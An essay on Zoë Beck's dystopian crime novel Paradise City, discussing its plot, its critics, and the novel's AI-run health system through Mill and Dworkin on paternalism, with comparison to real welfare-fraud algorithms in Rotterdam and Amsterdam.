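# Zoë Beck's novel Paradise City and its critique of algorithmic governance and paternalism

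## The novel, its author and the society it describes

Zoë Beck's *Paradise City* (2020) is a dystopian German crime thriller. It is set in a future Germany that looks after its citizens well but gives them little say in their care. A state health system named KOS collects data on people's bodies and movements, evaluates the data with AI and orders treatment. The heroine, Liina, works for Gallus, an independent news agency that checks reports from state sources. When her boss nearly dies, she starts looking into the story he was working on and finds that someone close to her holds power over the lives of almost everyone in the country. The novel's political subjects are paternalism, because people cannot refuse the care, and algorithmic governance, because software largely administers it.

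### Author and publication

Beck, born in 1975, writes crime fiction. According to Suhrkamp's *Zoë Beck* page, she has also translated Sally Rooney and Denise Mina from English, works in film and television, and publishes other writers' books under the imprint CulturBooks. Before *Paradise City*, she used a near-future setting in *The Supplier* (2017), a thriller about the London drug trade, and she returned to one in *Memoria* (2023), whose heroine has memories that seem to belong to someone else.

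Suhrkamp published *Paradise City* in June 2020 as a 280-page paperback. According to its *Paradise City* page for foreign publishers, Suhrkamp has since sold translation rights to publishers in Russia, Norway, Finland and Latvia. It has also sold audiobook rights to the German company Argon. A French sample translation by Claudine Layre, dated August 2021, covers the opening pages, 7 to 34.

### The setting

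Climate disasters and pandemics have reshaped Germany before the story opens. The sea has flooded the coasts and is still rising. Whole regions have emptied, and forest has grown over the abandoned villages. In *Suspense*, a feature for the Frankfurt Book Fair, Beck told Schmidt (2020) that she had imagined a population 40 to 50 percent below today's, which would leave Germany with roughly 42 to 50 million people. The government sits in Frankfurt, which has merged with the whole Rhine-Main area into one megacity. Berlin is a backdrop for tourists. According to the German blurb on jpc's *Paradise City* sales page, infrastructure works perfectly where it exists, algorithms steer nearly all of life, and everyone is fine as long as they ask no questions.

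Life in the megacity has its attractions. The literary scholar Karško (2021), in *Dystopia as a mirror to society*, mentions that private cars have vanished and that everyone there is in perfect health. Sartorius, in *Abgründe des Gesundheitswesens* ("Abysses of the health system"), adds general prosperity, apparently better relations between the sexes, and the disappearance of the traditional family as a norm. His largely hostile review appeared in July 2026 in *All Krimis Are Political*, an issue of the online magazine kritisch-lesen.de on crime fiction and politics. Both critics also mention the Parallels, people who live outside the managed society, by choice or because they were pushed out.

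Karško writes that everyone lives in Frankfurt, while Sartorius writes that most people do. Sartorius is closer to the text, because Beck begins the novel among those who stayed behind. Liina drives an electric vehicle through a forest in the Uckermark, a rural district north-east of Berlin, where 33 to 35 degrees counts as cooler than the city. Parrots fly overhead and a dead wolf lies under a fallen birch. The village she is looking for has lost its name sign and has only three inhabitants left. Their nearest neighbours live ten kilometres away, and nobody has been buried in the churchyard for twenty years. Satellite navigation works only intermittently, and a single doctor covers an enormous territory, mostly by video. Care still reaches patients in the waiting room at Prenzlau, the nearest town, where a screen set into a table offers advice on vaccination, diet, contraception and the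 benefits of an implanted health chip.

Accounts differ on how far in the future the novel is set. Karško puts it 100 years ahead, Suhrkamp's rights page describes "the near future", and Schmidt places it in the "not-too-distant" future. Two clues in the opening chapters suggest decades rather than a century. Liina, who is in her early thirties, dimly remembers air conditioners from kindergarten, though they have been illegal for years. An old man at Frankfurt station also recalls the term railway staff once used for a death on the tracks. In Layre's French translation it is *dommage personnel*, almost certainly a rendering of *Personenschaden*, a term familiar to German rail passengers in the early twenty-first century. If he heard it as a young man, the story takes place perhaps fifty or sixty years after the book came out, but this isn't proof, because railway jargon can last a long time.

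### The plot

Liina has recently come back from abroad and lives with her parents, who believe she is an interpreter. Her boss, Yassin Schiller, had promised her a part in a big story. Instead he sends her to the Uckermark to check a national news report that a jackal has torn a woman to pieces. She takes the assignment as an insult. Stories about dangerous animals appear nearly every week, and she regards this one as government propaganda for scrapping an expensive wildlife programme.

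Few people will talk to independent journalists, so Liina poses as a zoologist. The only eyewitness, asked to pick out the animal from a set of photographs, points confidently at a mangy fox. Ortlepp, the doctor on duty that night, claims she never examined the victim and shows Liina out. At the door she leans over Liina's shoulder and whispers that the woman does not exist.

That evening Özlem Gerlach, who founded Gallus with Yassin, is waiting in Liina's parents' flat. Yassin has fallen in front of an underground train and is in a coma. The authorities call it an accident, and his wife seems to think he jumped. Özlem has obtained four recordings of the fall. They show at least three people on the platform whose faces are blurred by illegal devices that block facial recognition. Two of them are right beside Yassin, so the footage does not show whether he jumped or someone pushed him. Liina,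 who is also Yassin's lover, notices that these two have more advanced blockers than the third.

She then remembers hearing him talk to someone named Kaya. Özlem concludes that this must be Kaya Erden, a celebrated investigative reporter who is now sixty. Erden gave up the work after she exposed a scandal over a harbour extension and received many threats. She is probably the only person who knows what Yassin was investigating, so the two women decide to visit her. The published sample ends here.

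The rest of this plot summary relies on the publisher's summaries and the critics. In the blurb that jpc prints, someone murders a female colleague who had been working with Yassin on the story Liina wanted. The blurb doesn't name the victim, but she is most likely Erden. Liina at first suspects a cover-up of a project at the health ministry. Then she learns that a person very close to her has the power to decide whether almost everyone in the country lives or dies, and that this power is getting out of control.

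According to Sartorius, Liina investigates a series of suicides in her immediate surroundings. She gradually uncovers cruelties that the city's elites have hushed up, and finds that she and the people around her are more deeply involved than she had thought. Sartorius criticizes the ending as "very private" because a story about an impenetrable system closes as a story about the heroine's personal relationships. Karško writes that Liina is caught up in a struggle with the technological system at the end. The two descriptions are compatible, since a struggle with KOS could well be a struggle with whoever controls it. None of these accounts identifies the person close to Liina, presumably to avoid spoiling the thriller.

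There is also a second version of the synopsis in circulation. On Suhrkamp's rights page the heroine is "Lina", the murdered colleague is "young", and the false trail is a large-scale trade in health information, with no mention of a ministry project. A translator's slip can't explain this, because the same version exists in German on Schweitzer Online's *Paradise City* page. Most likely it is an earlier synopsis, which someone wrote before the book was finished and nobody replaced. The opening chapters bear this out in two details: the heroine's name has a double *i*, and Kaya Erden, if she is the victim, is not young. On the false trail itself the published blurb is probably the better guide. (Sartorius, for his part, writes of hyenas where the novel has a jackal. Hyenas do turn up in the opening, but only among the photographs Liina shows to the witness.)

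### Composition and prizes

Beck did not conceive Paradise City, a novel about pandemics, surveillance and compulsory health care that appeared in June 2020, as a response to Covid-19. She told Schmidt that she had never had this pandemic in mind, although the experts she consulted kept telling her that a new virus outbreak was due at any time. She had been thinking of a mass epidemic, of bacteria resistant to many drugs, or of some kind of influenza. Sartorius reports, from Beck's public statements, that Beck conceived the book and wrote part of it before the pandemic. She may have finished it in the first months of 2020, so Covid-19 might have influenced individual passages, though not the outline.

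Beck's stated aim had more to do with knowledge than disease. She told Schmidt that she wanted most of all to show what happens when people ignore facts, when independent reporting no longer plays a role, and when research stays secret and nobody seems to care.

*Paradise City* took first place in the national category of the German Crime Fiction Prize for 2020, ahead of novels by Max Annas and Frank Göhre, as File 770's *Crime Fiction Awards Updates* reported. The international prize that year went to Denise Mina, one of the writers Beck translates. The jury consists of critics, literary scholars and crime booksellers. Suhrkamp's *Johannes Groschupf receives German Crime Fiction Prize 2019* (2020) quotes the criterion that applies to every winner, which is to give the genre new impulses "with original content and literary skill".

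In 2021 the Heinrich Böll Stiftung Baden-Württemberg, a regional branch of the foundation close to the German Greens, gave *Paradise City* its Politikkrimipreis for the best German-language crime novel on a social and political subject. Beck's peers also nominated the novel that year for the Friedrich-Glauser-Preis for crime writing and the Kurd Laßwitz Preis for science fiction.

### Paternalism and algorithmic governance

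Suhrkamp's collection of press comments quotes Marlen Hobrack in the weekly *der Freitag*, "Evil is rooted in good." This is close to the philosophical problem of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. It must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person must not have consented to it, and the only reason for it must be a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise serve their good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic so far as it exists to protect the riders. Quarantine for an infectious patient is not, or not mainly, because its purpose is to protect other people.

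In the Prenzlau waiting room, Liina pours herself a glass of water from a jug on the table. The receptionist gives her a smile that she takes as a reminder to drink in the heat, and she is glad that he doesn't say it aloud. She may find this irritating, but it isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense, since she was free to leave the water where it was. By contrast, Beck told Schmidt that with the novel's health app, people who fall ill can no longer decide how to deal with their own illness, even when they endanger nobody. In those cases, the loss of choice can't be justified by preventing harm to others, as quarantine is, but only by the good of the patient.

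Dworkin also separates soft from hard paternalism, using an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist will hold him back only to make sure that he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may stop him anyway. As Beck describes them, the treatment orders in the novel are hard paternalism, because an adult who fully understands the diagnosis still has no choice.

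Algorithmic governance uses automated collection and evaluation of data about people to steer their conduct. A system records what people do or the state of their bodies, and a program turns the record into a score, a warning or a forecast. That result leads to an action, such as the delivery of medicine or the summons to the doctor in Beck's novel. An ordinary statute sets a general rule that citizens can read beforehand and may choose to break, accepting the consequences. An automated system, by contrast, can treat each person according to their own data and act before they have done anything.

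Paternalism and algorithmic governance can each exist without the other. The helmet law needs no computer, and a bank that scores loan applicants automatically does so to protect its own money, not for the applicants' good. Not every intrusive decision in the novel is clearly algorithmic, either. Liina is waiting for permission to have a flat of her own, and the opening chapters leave open whether a clerk or a program will decide. In KOS, though, Beck combines the two concepts. The state claims to know what is good for each person and has the measurements to act on that claim every day.

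## Health and safety in exchange for freedom

Most of those measurements come from the smartcase, a smartphone-like device that people in the novel carry. Sartorius, who gives the fullest account of KOS, writes that smartcases monitor all inhabitants' movements, activities, and even blood and urine values. Once the AI has evaluated the readings, drones deliver medicine. Beck told Schmidt that the health app also gives people instructions on how to behave.

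Neither of them explains how a phone can measure blood. The most likely answer is the implanted health chip, since a sensor under the skin could take readings that a phone can't, but this is a guess. The chip appears only once in the opening chapters, on the waiting-room screen in Prenzlau that recommends it. If the authorities still have to persuade people to get the chip, it is presumably not compulsory, at least in the countryside.

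The smartcase has everyday uses too. Liina watches her secretly filmed interview on it, and in the chapters translated into French, it unlocks her parents' flat at her command. Anyone who left the device behind to escape KOS would therefore need another way to open their front door.

Outside the city, people still make many of the medical decisions. Ortlepp, the doctor in Prenzlau, tells Liina that patients contact her and stream their situation to her monitor. She then decides whether to call them in, prescribe something, give advice or send someone from the nearest emergency station. She also offers to scan Liina, who looks tired, but drops the matter when Liina declines. Liina's freedom to refuse seems to conflict with Beck's remark to Schmidt that sick people can no longer decide how to deal with their own illness. But Liina is there under a false name to ask questions, not as a patient,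 and the poor data connection in the Uckermark probably makes KOS weaker there than in Frankfurt.

### The case for the system

Beck gives KOS real achievements. Even Sartorius, who dislikes the novel, writes that the system improves the quality of life. Liina sees a small sign of this in the opening chapters. Ortlepp's medical assistant is just over fifty, but to her he looks much younger and healthier than the three villagers on the churchyard bench, who are in their early thirties and groan as they stretch their legs. She is not a neutral observer, since she also finds him more intelligent than them.

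Liina's own body is better evidence. She has a thin scar between her breasts, tells Ortlepp that she takes a low dose of immunosuppressants, and swallows capsules to slow her pulse. Beck does not name the operation in these chapters, but the details fit a heart transplant, after which patients take such drugs to prevent rejection of the new organ. "One is so well looked after these days," Liina tells the doctor with feigned enthusiasm, in her role as a zoologist, but it seems to be true of her. She may well owe her life to the medicine of the state whose news reports she checks.

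The history of the novel's Germany strengthens the case, because survivors of the pandemics that helped to nearly halve the population have good reason to want early warning of the next outbreak. A system that regularly reads everyone's blood values might find an infection before the carrier feels ill or passes it on. A defender can point out that diseases that don't spread also take away freedom. Someone who has a stroke at fifty because nobody noticed their high blood pressure loses far more choices than someone who has to take a tablet.

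Schmidt put a short version of this defence to Beck, saying that there are advantages to no longer having to worry about one's health. Beck did not dispute this, but answered that ethical questions arise as well. For example, she said, nobody can simply skip work for a day, and somebody has to determine "the limits of when life is no longer worth living".

Most citizens also seem content, which a defender of the system could mistake for consent. Consent requires knowing what is proposed and being free to refuse it, as when a patient agrees to an operation. In the waiting room, Liina runs through the usual excuses for not caring whether the news is true: everyone lies anyway, we can't change it, and why dig in the dirt when we are doing fine? Beck combines resignation and comfort here, but neither amounts to consent. People who believe they can't change a system haven't thereby agreed to it.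 Those who are doing fine may be glad of the system, but nobody ever asked them, and their comfort gives them a reason not to find out what else it does.

Hardly anyone, in any country, has personally agreed to the health system they live under. But voters in a democracy can change theirs, whereas Sartorius calls the regime in the novel autocratic. It is also uncertain whether people in this Germany are content, because officially nobody there takes their own life, and the state media no longer mention suicides.

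### The abortions and the Parallels

According to Sartorius, women in the novel regularly undergo abortions against their will. He doesn't say who orders them or on what grounds. The screen in Prenzlau offers information about abortion, so the procedure is also an ordinary service there for women who want it.

Critics disagree about how much choice the Parallels have. Sartorius quotes the novel's definition of them as people "who did not want to belong" (p. 125), but doubts that "want" is the right word in a society that shuts people out. Karško describes them as people with impairments or chronic diseases whom the government has pushed to the edge of town, where they live without any infrastructure.

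The wording on page 125 helps to reconcile the two accounts. With the German phrase *so nannte man* ("that was what people called"), Beck reports how other people speak of the Parallels, not necessarily what she wants her readers to believe. Comfortable city residents have an obvious motive for thinking that those outside left by choice, and Karško may be describing what Liina finds when she looks for herself.

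Karško's account needs qualifying, because chronic illness alone can't get a person expelled. Liina depends on daily medication and lives on the ninth floor with a view of a lake. Perhaps the authorities keep patients who can work and whose condition they can control. Choice and expulsion may also overlap. Someone who refuses the treatment KOS orders, loses access to care and then becomes chronically ill has in a sense both left and been driven out. The government doesn't push everyone outwards, either. The three villagers complain that it is pressing them to resettle.

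If the abortions are meant to prevent the birth of children with predicted illnesses or impairments, they would be part of the same policy as the exclusion of the Parallels, and Beck's remark about lives no longer worth living would apply to both. None of the critics says this, but it would explain why a state so proud of its care has both practices.

### Why a healthy average proves little

Forced abortion and the expulsion of the sick are the worst things in the novel, but they are poor examples of paternalism because they are not meant to benefit the people who suffer them. A doctor who forced an abortion on a woman solely to save her life would be acting paternalistically, but a state that does so to have a healthier population is using her for somebody else's benefit. Expelling a sick man to a place without infrastructure does nothing for him either. A reader could therefore support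 paternalistic measures such as helmet laws and sugar taxes and still condemn both practices.

They count instead against a particular goal, namely raising the average health of a population. An invented example makes this clear. A city has 1,000 inhabitants, and its health system gives each of them a score from 0 to 100. 900 people score 90 and 100 people score 40, so the average is

(900 × 90 + 100 × 40) / 1,000 = 85.

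The city now expels the 100 sick people and stops counting them. The average rises to 90, though nobody is any healthier. Without expelling anyone, doctors could have reached that average only by raising all 100 patients from 40 to 90, a complete cure. If the expelled people then lose their care and fall from 40 to 30, the average for all 1,000 drops to 84, but the city still reports 90.

An abortion that prevents the birth of a child with a low predicted score protects the average in the same way. A program whose only target was the average among residents could therefore recommend both measures without being programmed to be cruel. If the average also included the people who had been expelled, expelling them would no longer improve it. The published accounts don't reveal KOS's goal, and Sartorius finds the health autocracy unfathomable almost to the end, so this example can't be taken as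 an explanation of the plot. But it does show how Karško could be right both that everyone in the city is in perfect health and that people with chronic diseases live at its edge with nothing.

### If KOS harmed no one

A defender can concede all this and propose an improved KOS that keeps only the compulsory care. Under this version, there are no forced abortions, nobody has to leave, doctors treat the Parallels like everyone else, and the whole population lives longer.

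John Stuart Mill would still object, because he argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. His rule permits quarantine but would not let KOS treat a competent adult for diabetes against their will. Beck made the same distinction in her remark about patients who endanger nobody.

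Mill opposes paternalism partly because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. KOS weakens this argument, since it may detect a disease long before the patient feels anything. But blood values don't determine what a treatment is worth to the person who has to live with it. A violinist whose heart medicine makes her hands shake may prefer a shorter life in which she can play. KOS can measure the tremor and estimate how many years she would lose without the medicine, but it can't tell from either figure how much playing matters to her.

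A more advanced KOS might learn to predict even that. Mill has another argument that would still apply, because it doesn't depend on who knows more. He thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if others could design a better one, and that people develop judgement only by using it. A defender of KOS could object that this argument is too grand for decisions about medication. Most patients are happy to leave such decisions to a doctor, and nobody develops as a person by forgetting to take their pills. That is fair, but patients can take a decision back from their doctor the next day, and they can't take it back from KOS, however pleasant the results may be. For a similar reason, Mill held that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, since they would be giving up all later use of it.

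Beck's example of the missed day at work fits Mill's principle less well. Mill did not want anyone punished simply for being drunk, but he thought it right to punish a policeman who was drunk on duty, because he had obligations to other people. An employee who pretends to be ill also breaks an obligation. Beck's readers are probably troubled instead that the state would know about it at once, every time. Most people rely on having a little room to break minor rules without consequences, and continuous measurement removes it.

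Making KOS voluntary would be the simplest repair, but it might not be enough. In *Die Gesellschaft der Wearables* ("The Society of Wearables"), an essay on smartwatches and fitness trackers, Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019) argue that with these devices, which nobody has to buy, control that respects freedom can turn, almost unnoticed, into freedom that is itself controlled. They take the idea from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought flexible controls "with a free appearance" were replacing the old discipline of prisons, barracks and schools.

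Their main example is a commercial for the Apple Watch. A man in his mid-thirties is drinking tea on the sofa when his double appears, wearing a watch that signals it is time to stand up. The two go outside and meet a series of increasingly fit doubles, the last of whom overtakes the others on the beach and dives into the sea. According to the slogan, the viewer has a better self within. The watch displays moving, exercising and standing as coloured rings, which the wearer is supposed to close every day. Nosthoff and Maschewski point out that the race has no finish, because each improved self is only the starting point for the next, and that wearers drive themselves on believing they are doing what they want.

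One of the health functions they list is a counter for glasses of water, which would have given Liina the reminder that the medical assistant in Prenzlau kept to himself.

The weakness of their argument is that a commercial is evidence of what Apple hopes to sell, and much less of how people live with the product. Many buyers already wanted to exercise more, and the watch helps them do it. Mill accepted advice and persuasion, so he would probably not have objected. Nosthoff and Maschewski are more convincing about cases where refusal becomes difficult. People can stop wearing a fitness tracker, but it is harder to do without a device that also opens the front door, in a country where the state both recommends the health chip and runs most of the news. Under those conditions, KOS would rarely need to order anyone to do anything. Even if KOS were harmless and officially voluntary, citizens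 would still have a political complaint, because someone else decides what counts as healthy and they have no means of changing it.

### Grey areas

Almost every reader will condemn the novel's forced abortions, and can then reject KOS without deciding whether compulsory care would be acceptable if it worked. This supports Sartorius's main complaint that Beck's dystopia has no grey areas and that anyone with halfway liberal views would reject it from page one.

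Marlen Hobrack's comment that the novel's evil is rooted in good is in tension with Sartorius's reading but doesn't flatly contradict it. She describes where the evil comes from, while he describes how quickly a reader recognises it, and a health system can begin with good intentions and still be plainly monstrous by the time the story starts. Her comment is one of only two sentences from her review on Suhrkamp's rights page for the novel. The same page quotes Matthias Schümann of the broadcaster NDR, who praises Beck for leading readers into the normality of a future everyday life. A publisher picks such lines to sell books, so they carry less weight than a full review.

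Still, Sartorius overstates his case. The first page describes birdsong, heat and a fallen tree, and he writes elsewhere in the review that the system's repressive character emerges only gradually. The opening chapters are also ambiguous, since Ortlepp serves a system she seems to distrust and Liina works against a state whose medicine she depends on.

His criticism of the writing is more convincing. He finds the language conventional and the dialogue all in one tone, and notes that the chapters named after individual characters sound like the rest. He argues that Ursula K. Le Guin and the German novelist Dietmar Dath break down the strict opposition between utopia and dystopia, and suggests ways of doing so, such as reversing the perspective or setting different worlds side by side. If he is right about the voices, readers get little chance to see KOS as a contented citizen sees it.

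Citing the sociologists Carolin Amlinger and Oliver Nachtwey, he also describes a sweeping distrust of all state action that spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, and regrets that Beck did not use her health autocracy to examine it critically. Beck did at least keep her distance from that distrust in public, telling Schmidt that Germany's coronavirus app differed from the one in her novel because it was entirely voluntary and did not report personal information.

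Juli Zeh had already written a well-known German novel about a health dictatorship, *Corpus Delicti* (2009), in which a biologist turns against the state after her brother's suicide in jail. In *Selbstzeugnisse zur Gattungsfrage bei „Corpus Delicti“* ("Statements on the question of genre"), Zeh explains that she deliberately left technology in the background, although sensors and implanted chips do occur, because she was writing about the attitudes of her own time. Beck, by contrast, builds her plot around the technology. Zeh wanted a world that at first looks utopian but turns out to be totalitarian at its core, which is close to the ambiguity that Sartorius finds lacking in *Paradise City*. She also presents the case for the other side more explicitly than Beck does. She argues that good will leads to catastrophe as well as ill will, above all when someone tries to make a whole society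 happy, but that a politics that refused every attempt to improve people's lives would lose its legitimacy. She considers trying to make things better dangerous, but making them worse reprehensible and keeping everything as it is senseless.

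## Hidden decisions and the role of the press

Good intentions do less damage when someone can report their consequences. In *Paradise City*, a handful of journalists do this reporting. State news agencies dominate the media, and the authorities do what they can to discredit everyone else.

### How state news misleads

A few simple questions are enough to discredit the jackal story. Igor, the villager who says he saw the animal tear a woman to pieces, tells it to Liina in almost the same words he used that morning and on the national news. The scratches on his leg have nearly healed, to his regret, and in his photograph they could just as well have come from a fork. Another picture shows him beaming with both thumbs up and his leg in a thick bandage. He picks out a photo of a mangy fox and, with the air of an expert, calls it a golden jackal. Beck doesn't say whether anyone coached him, and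 he may simply enjoy being "the star of the Uckermark", as his friend Fritz calls him.

The victim is harder to check. Ortlepp says that the woman was already dead when a volunteer paramedic reached her, that the body presumably went straight to the forensic department, and that it was impossible to tell whether the wounds were bites. Liina asks for the woman's name, sees the doctor hesitate and suggests data protection as the excuse herself. Privacy thus becomes the reason for withholding a name from a reporter, in a country where the state reads people's blood values. Ortlepp then whispers that the woman does not exist.

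The motives behind two earlier reports were clearer. In the first, herds of wild boar had supposedly destroyed at least ten hectares of farmland near Munich and badly reduced the harvest. A quick check showed that the soil had been too dry, and the boar story had come from the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for irrigation. In the second, two months before the novel opens, a bear was said to have killed several chickens on a farm. The chickens had died because someone ignored the hygiene rules, and such farms are too secure for a bear to get near them. The minister for animal protection thinks it would be counterproductive to tell the public this.

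Liina can only guess who gains from the jackal. Besides the plan to scrap a wildlife programme, she considers people who want to carry weapons in remote areas and make hunting legal again. She makes a note to look into the gun lobby, deletes it because the story bores her, then feels guilty and retypes it. Yassin had told her there might be more to the matter, and he may have been right, since it is more serious for a state to invent a death than to blame a boar for a dry field.

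The state media mislead the public about suicides by leaving things out. When Liina gets back to Frankfurt, she notices closed streets in the centre and checks the news. A single item about a "terrible accident" on Theaterplatz, which has left one person badly hurt, is running in a loop. Passengers around her murmur about an attack, as they do after every disruption, though nobody ever confirms one. Others suspect a suicide, and Beck writes that the official silence has made people obsessed with the idea. Liina's tram arrives and she forgets about it. Although she checks state news for a living, she doesn't learn from the report that the injured person is her boss, Yassin, who has fallen.

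### Gallus and its methods

Gallus takes its name from the district where it started. It lives on private donations, some from abroad, because nobody pays for news any more. The authorities cite these donations as proof that it isn't independent. The charge is not absurd, since a foreign donor might have their own reasons to embarrass a government. State radio, meanwhile, describes itself as free, critical and independent, so citizens can't rely on such labels to choose between the two.

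"Truth press" is a mocking label too. It appears to reverse *Lügenpresse* ("lying press"), an old insult that right-wing demonstrators in Germany revived in 2014. In the waiting room, Liina thinks of "truth press" and "fanatics" as the sort of names other people call her colleagues. In the French translation, the journalists who still contradict the state also call themselves the "truth press" ironically.

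Liina poses as Karin Müller, a shy zoologist with supposedly good contacts in government, and films the villagers with a camera in the frame of her sunglasses. Her first rule of lying is to stay close to the truth. When Ortlepp, a doctor, points at her neckline, where the glasses are hanging, Liina briefly thinks the doctor has found the camera, but Ortlepp is looking at her scar. Ortlepp seems wary enough to suspect that someone might be recording any conversation, and Liina, a journalist, is recording this one.

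Gallus thus deceives people to correct deceptions. The defence is that asking openly would get no answers, and that the footage lets others judge what Igor said. But the three men never agreed to appear in a film, and Karin's promise to raise their problems with the government is worthless. Such deception also gives the authorities a true story to use against the agency.

Liina only gathers material. Ethan, the agency's audio and video specialist, will produce the report, while Özlem looks after money and security. Researchers normally stay anonymous so that they can work on the next story. Many people lost their jobs over the harbour scandal that Kaya Erden exposed more than ten years earlier, but the threats against her began only when somebody found out that she was behind the revelations.

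Not so long ago in the novel's Germany, reporting could evidently bring people down. Gallus still occasionally causes enough of a stir to force the government to act, but its findings often come to nothing. Its staff tell themselves that if they convince even one person, they will convince more next time. Liina is less patient and tells Özlem that the jackal research will have almost no effect on public opinion.

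### The four videos

Özlem's recordings of Yassin's fall need closer examination. In the first, from a surveillance camera in the underground station, Yassin pushes through the crowd towards the front of the platform, stands on tiptoe and looks towards the approaching train. Then he falls forward onto the tracks. Two more cameras show the scene from other angles. The fourth, in the driver's cab, shows him falling in front of the train but not what happened behind him.

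Ethan has already examined all four recordings and found no sign of a deepfake or other manipulation. Liina goes through the crowd in slow motion, trying to memorise where everyone is standing, and asks again whether the footage is genuine, because something doesn't fit. One face blocker leaves a coarse grey patch like old-fashioned pixelation, while the two beside Yassin produce an even, silvery flow. Özlem hadn't noticed the difference and wants Ethan to check it.

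The blockers hide the three people's motives as well as their faces, since an activist protesting against facial recognition and someone with a crime to conceal would both use one. The pair beside Yassin have better technology than he does, which suggests money or official backing, though the opening chapters don't establish either. If Sartorius is right that smartcases record everyone's movements, the authorities should be able to identify the pair without seeing their faces, unless the two left their devices at home or someone altered the data. The official verdict of an accident therefore looks careless at best.

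Sartorius quotes Walter Benjamin's idea that the detective story was originally about how an individual's traces disappear in the big-city crowd. He complains that Beck wastes her megacity because she rarely describes crowds. The platform scene is a good exception. People in Beck's city need equipment to disappear because the cameras can follow everyone, whereas in Benjamin's city there are too many people to follow.

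### Why most people do not care

Liina runs through excuses in the waiting room. The one most useful to the state is the belief that everyone lies anyway, because it spares people the trouble of finding out who is lying in a particular case.

This assumption helps to explain why Gallus's findings have little effect. An exposé works on people who are angry to learn they have been deceived. People who already assume every report is a lie learn nothing new from it, and they have no more reason to trust Gallus than the ministry. Liina says the jackal story is so obviously fake that nobody will believe it. If she is right, the state does not need people to believe its stories. A ministry that has let the fields dry out needs an excuse for the poor harvest, and any excuse will do if nobody questions it further.

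Liina may be too hard on her fellow citizens, however. The passengers in Frankfurt do want to know what happened on Theaterplatz. They doubt that it was an "accident" and suggest other explanations to each other, but they can't check them, so they are left with rumours.

### Three kinds of opacity

So far the obstacle has been people who know the truth and hide it. But opacity, where the people affected by a decision can't find out how or why it was made, can have other causes. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three. A company or state may deliberately keep its methods secret. The methods may be open to inspection, but most people don't know how to read code. Or a machine-learning system may be so complex that even an expert with full access can't translate its workings into reasons a person could follow. One of her examples is a neural network that recognises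 handwritten digits, but whose internal steps don't correspond to the strokes and loops by which a human reader tells a 3 from an 8.

Beck's opening is almost entirely about deliberate secrecy. The agriculture ministry knows about the dry soil, the minister knows why the chickens died, and Ortlepp knows that there was no dead woman. Lack of technical knowledge plays a small part in the video scene, where Özlem holds the evidence but misses what Liina sees. Gallus solves that problem by employing Ethan. Liina also has an expert at home, her mother, who is a data architect. Liina sometimes wonders whether her parents are living under false identities too, and laughs at the thought. Given how the story ends, this may be a clue or a false trail.

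Complexity is the harder problem for a reporter. Suppose KOS refuses a 70-year-old woman a new heart. If an official refused her to save money, a leaked memo would expose it. But if a program weighed 4,000 of her measurements against the records of millions of other patients, there may be no memo, and a true explanation might consist of 4,000 small numbers. Liina could secretly film everyone in the health ministry and still not find anyone who knew the reason.

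Reviews suggest that KOS's decisions come to light through their victims and through someone Liina knows, and none describes her analysing the software. Karško writes that cracks, such as the existence of the Parallels, reveal the world behind the controlling algorithm. Sartorius dislikes the novel's private ending, and the blurb mentions a powerful person. Both details suggest that somebody close to Liina has been keeping a secret. Since the powerful person's power gets out of control, the later chapters may also contain a system that its owner no longer understands, but nobody who has written about them says so.

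According to the editorial of *All Krimis Are Political*, crime novels mostly end with a resolution that restores the disturbed order. The genre therefore favours secrets that a culprit can confess, since a decision that nobody can explain leaves the heroine with no one to unmask.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists have investigated real systems of this sort. Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and high scores could lead to an investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

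Nobody could follow all the model's calculations by reading them, so the reporters ran invented people through it and changed their characteristics to see how the score moved. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. Experts who reviewed the model thought it did little better than picking people at random. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's own auditors.

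Amsterdam tried to do better with a system called Smart Check, which Lighthouse Reports examined with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* in 2025. The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics and left out obvious ones such as nationality and gender. The first version still wrongly flagged immigrants more often than others. Developers corrected for this, and in 2023 the city tested the system on about 1,600 real applications. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, so the city abandoned it.

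The Rotterdam experiment supports Beck's faith in reporters because it shows that they can investigate complex software without understanding every step, as long as they can run it. Rotterdam handed over its model under a law, and Amsterdam gave access by choice. Gallus could expect neither from an autocracy and would need an insider. Beck gives Liina access that few real journalists have by placing the person with the power so close to her. Both cities had already stopped their systems themselves before the press explained to the public what had gone wrong. That explanation is valuable, but it is less than Liina hopes for.

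### The objection about distrust

A novel in which the health state lies and reporters find out could also please readers who think every health ministry lies. This danger underlies Sartorius's regret that Beck did not examine the distrust of the Covid-19 years. As he summarises Amlinger and Nachtwey's *Gekränkte Freiheit* ("Offended Freedom", 2022), the distrust grew out of decades of neoliberalism, under which people learned to treat individual autonomy as absolute. This attitude hinders collective, targeted criticism of the state and so ends up supporting the state. Thrillers are the most widely read genre in Germany, and Sartorius thinks a thriller could have unsettled these distrustful readers.

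The timing partly excuses Beck, whose novel came out only months into the pandemic and two years before the book he cites. But distrust of the authorities and the press was not new in Germany, as the chants of "lying press" show.

A better reply is that Gallus checks claims one by one. Liina asks which animal Igor saw, who examined the body and whether the videos are genuine, even though she badly wants to believe that Yassin didn't jump. Some people in the novel do distrust everyone. They say that everyone lies and therefore do nothing, which benefits the government. Amlinger and Nachtwey make a similar argument.

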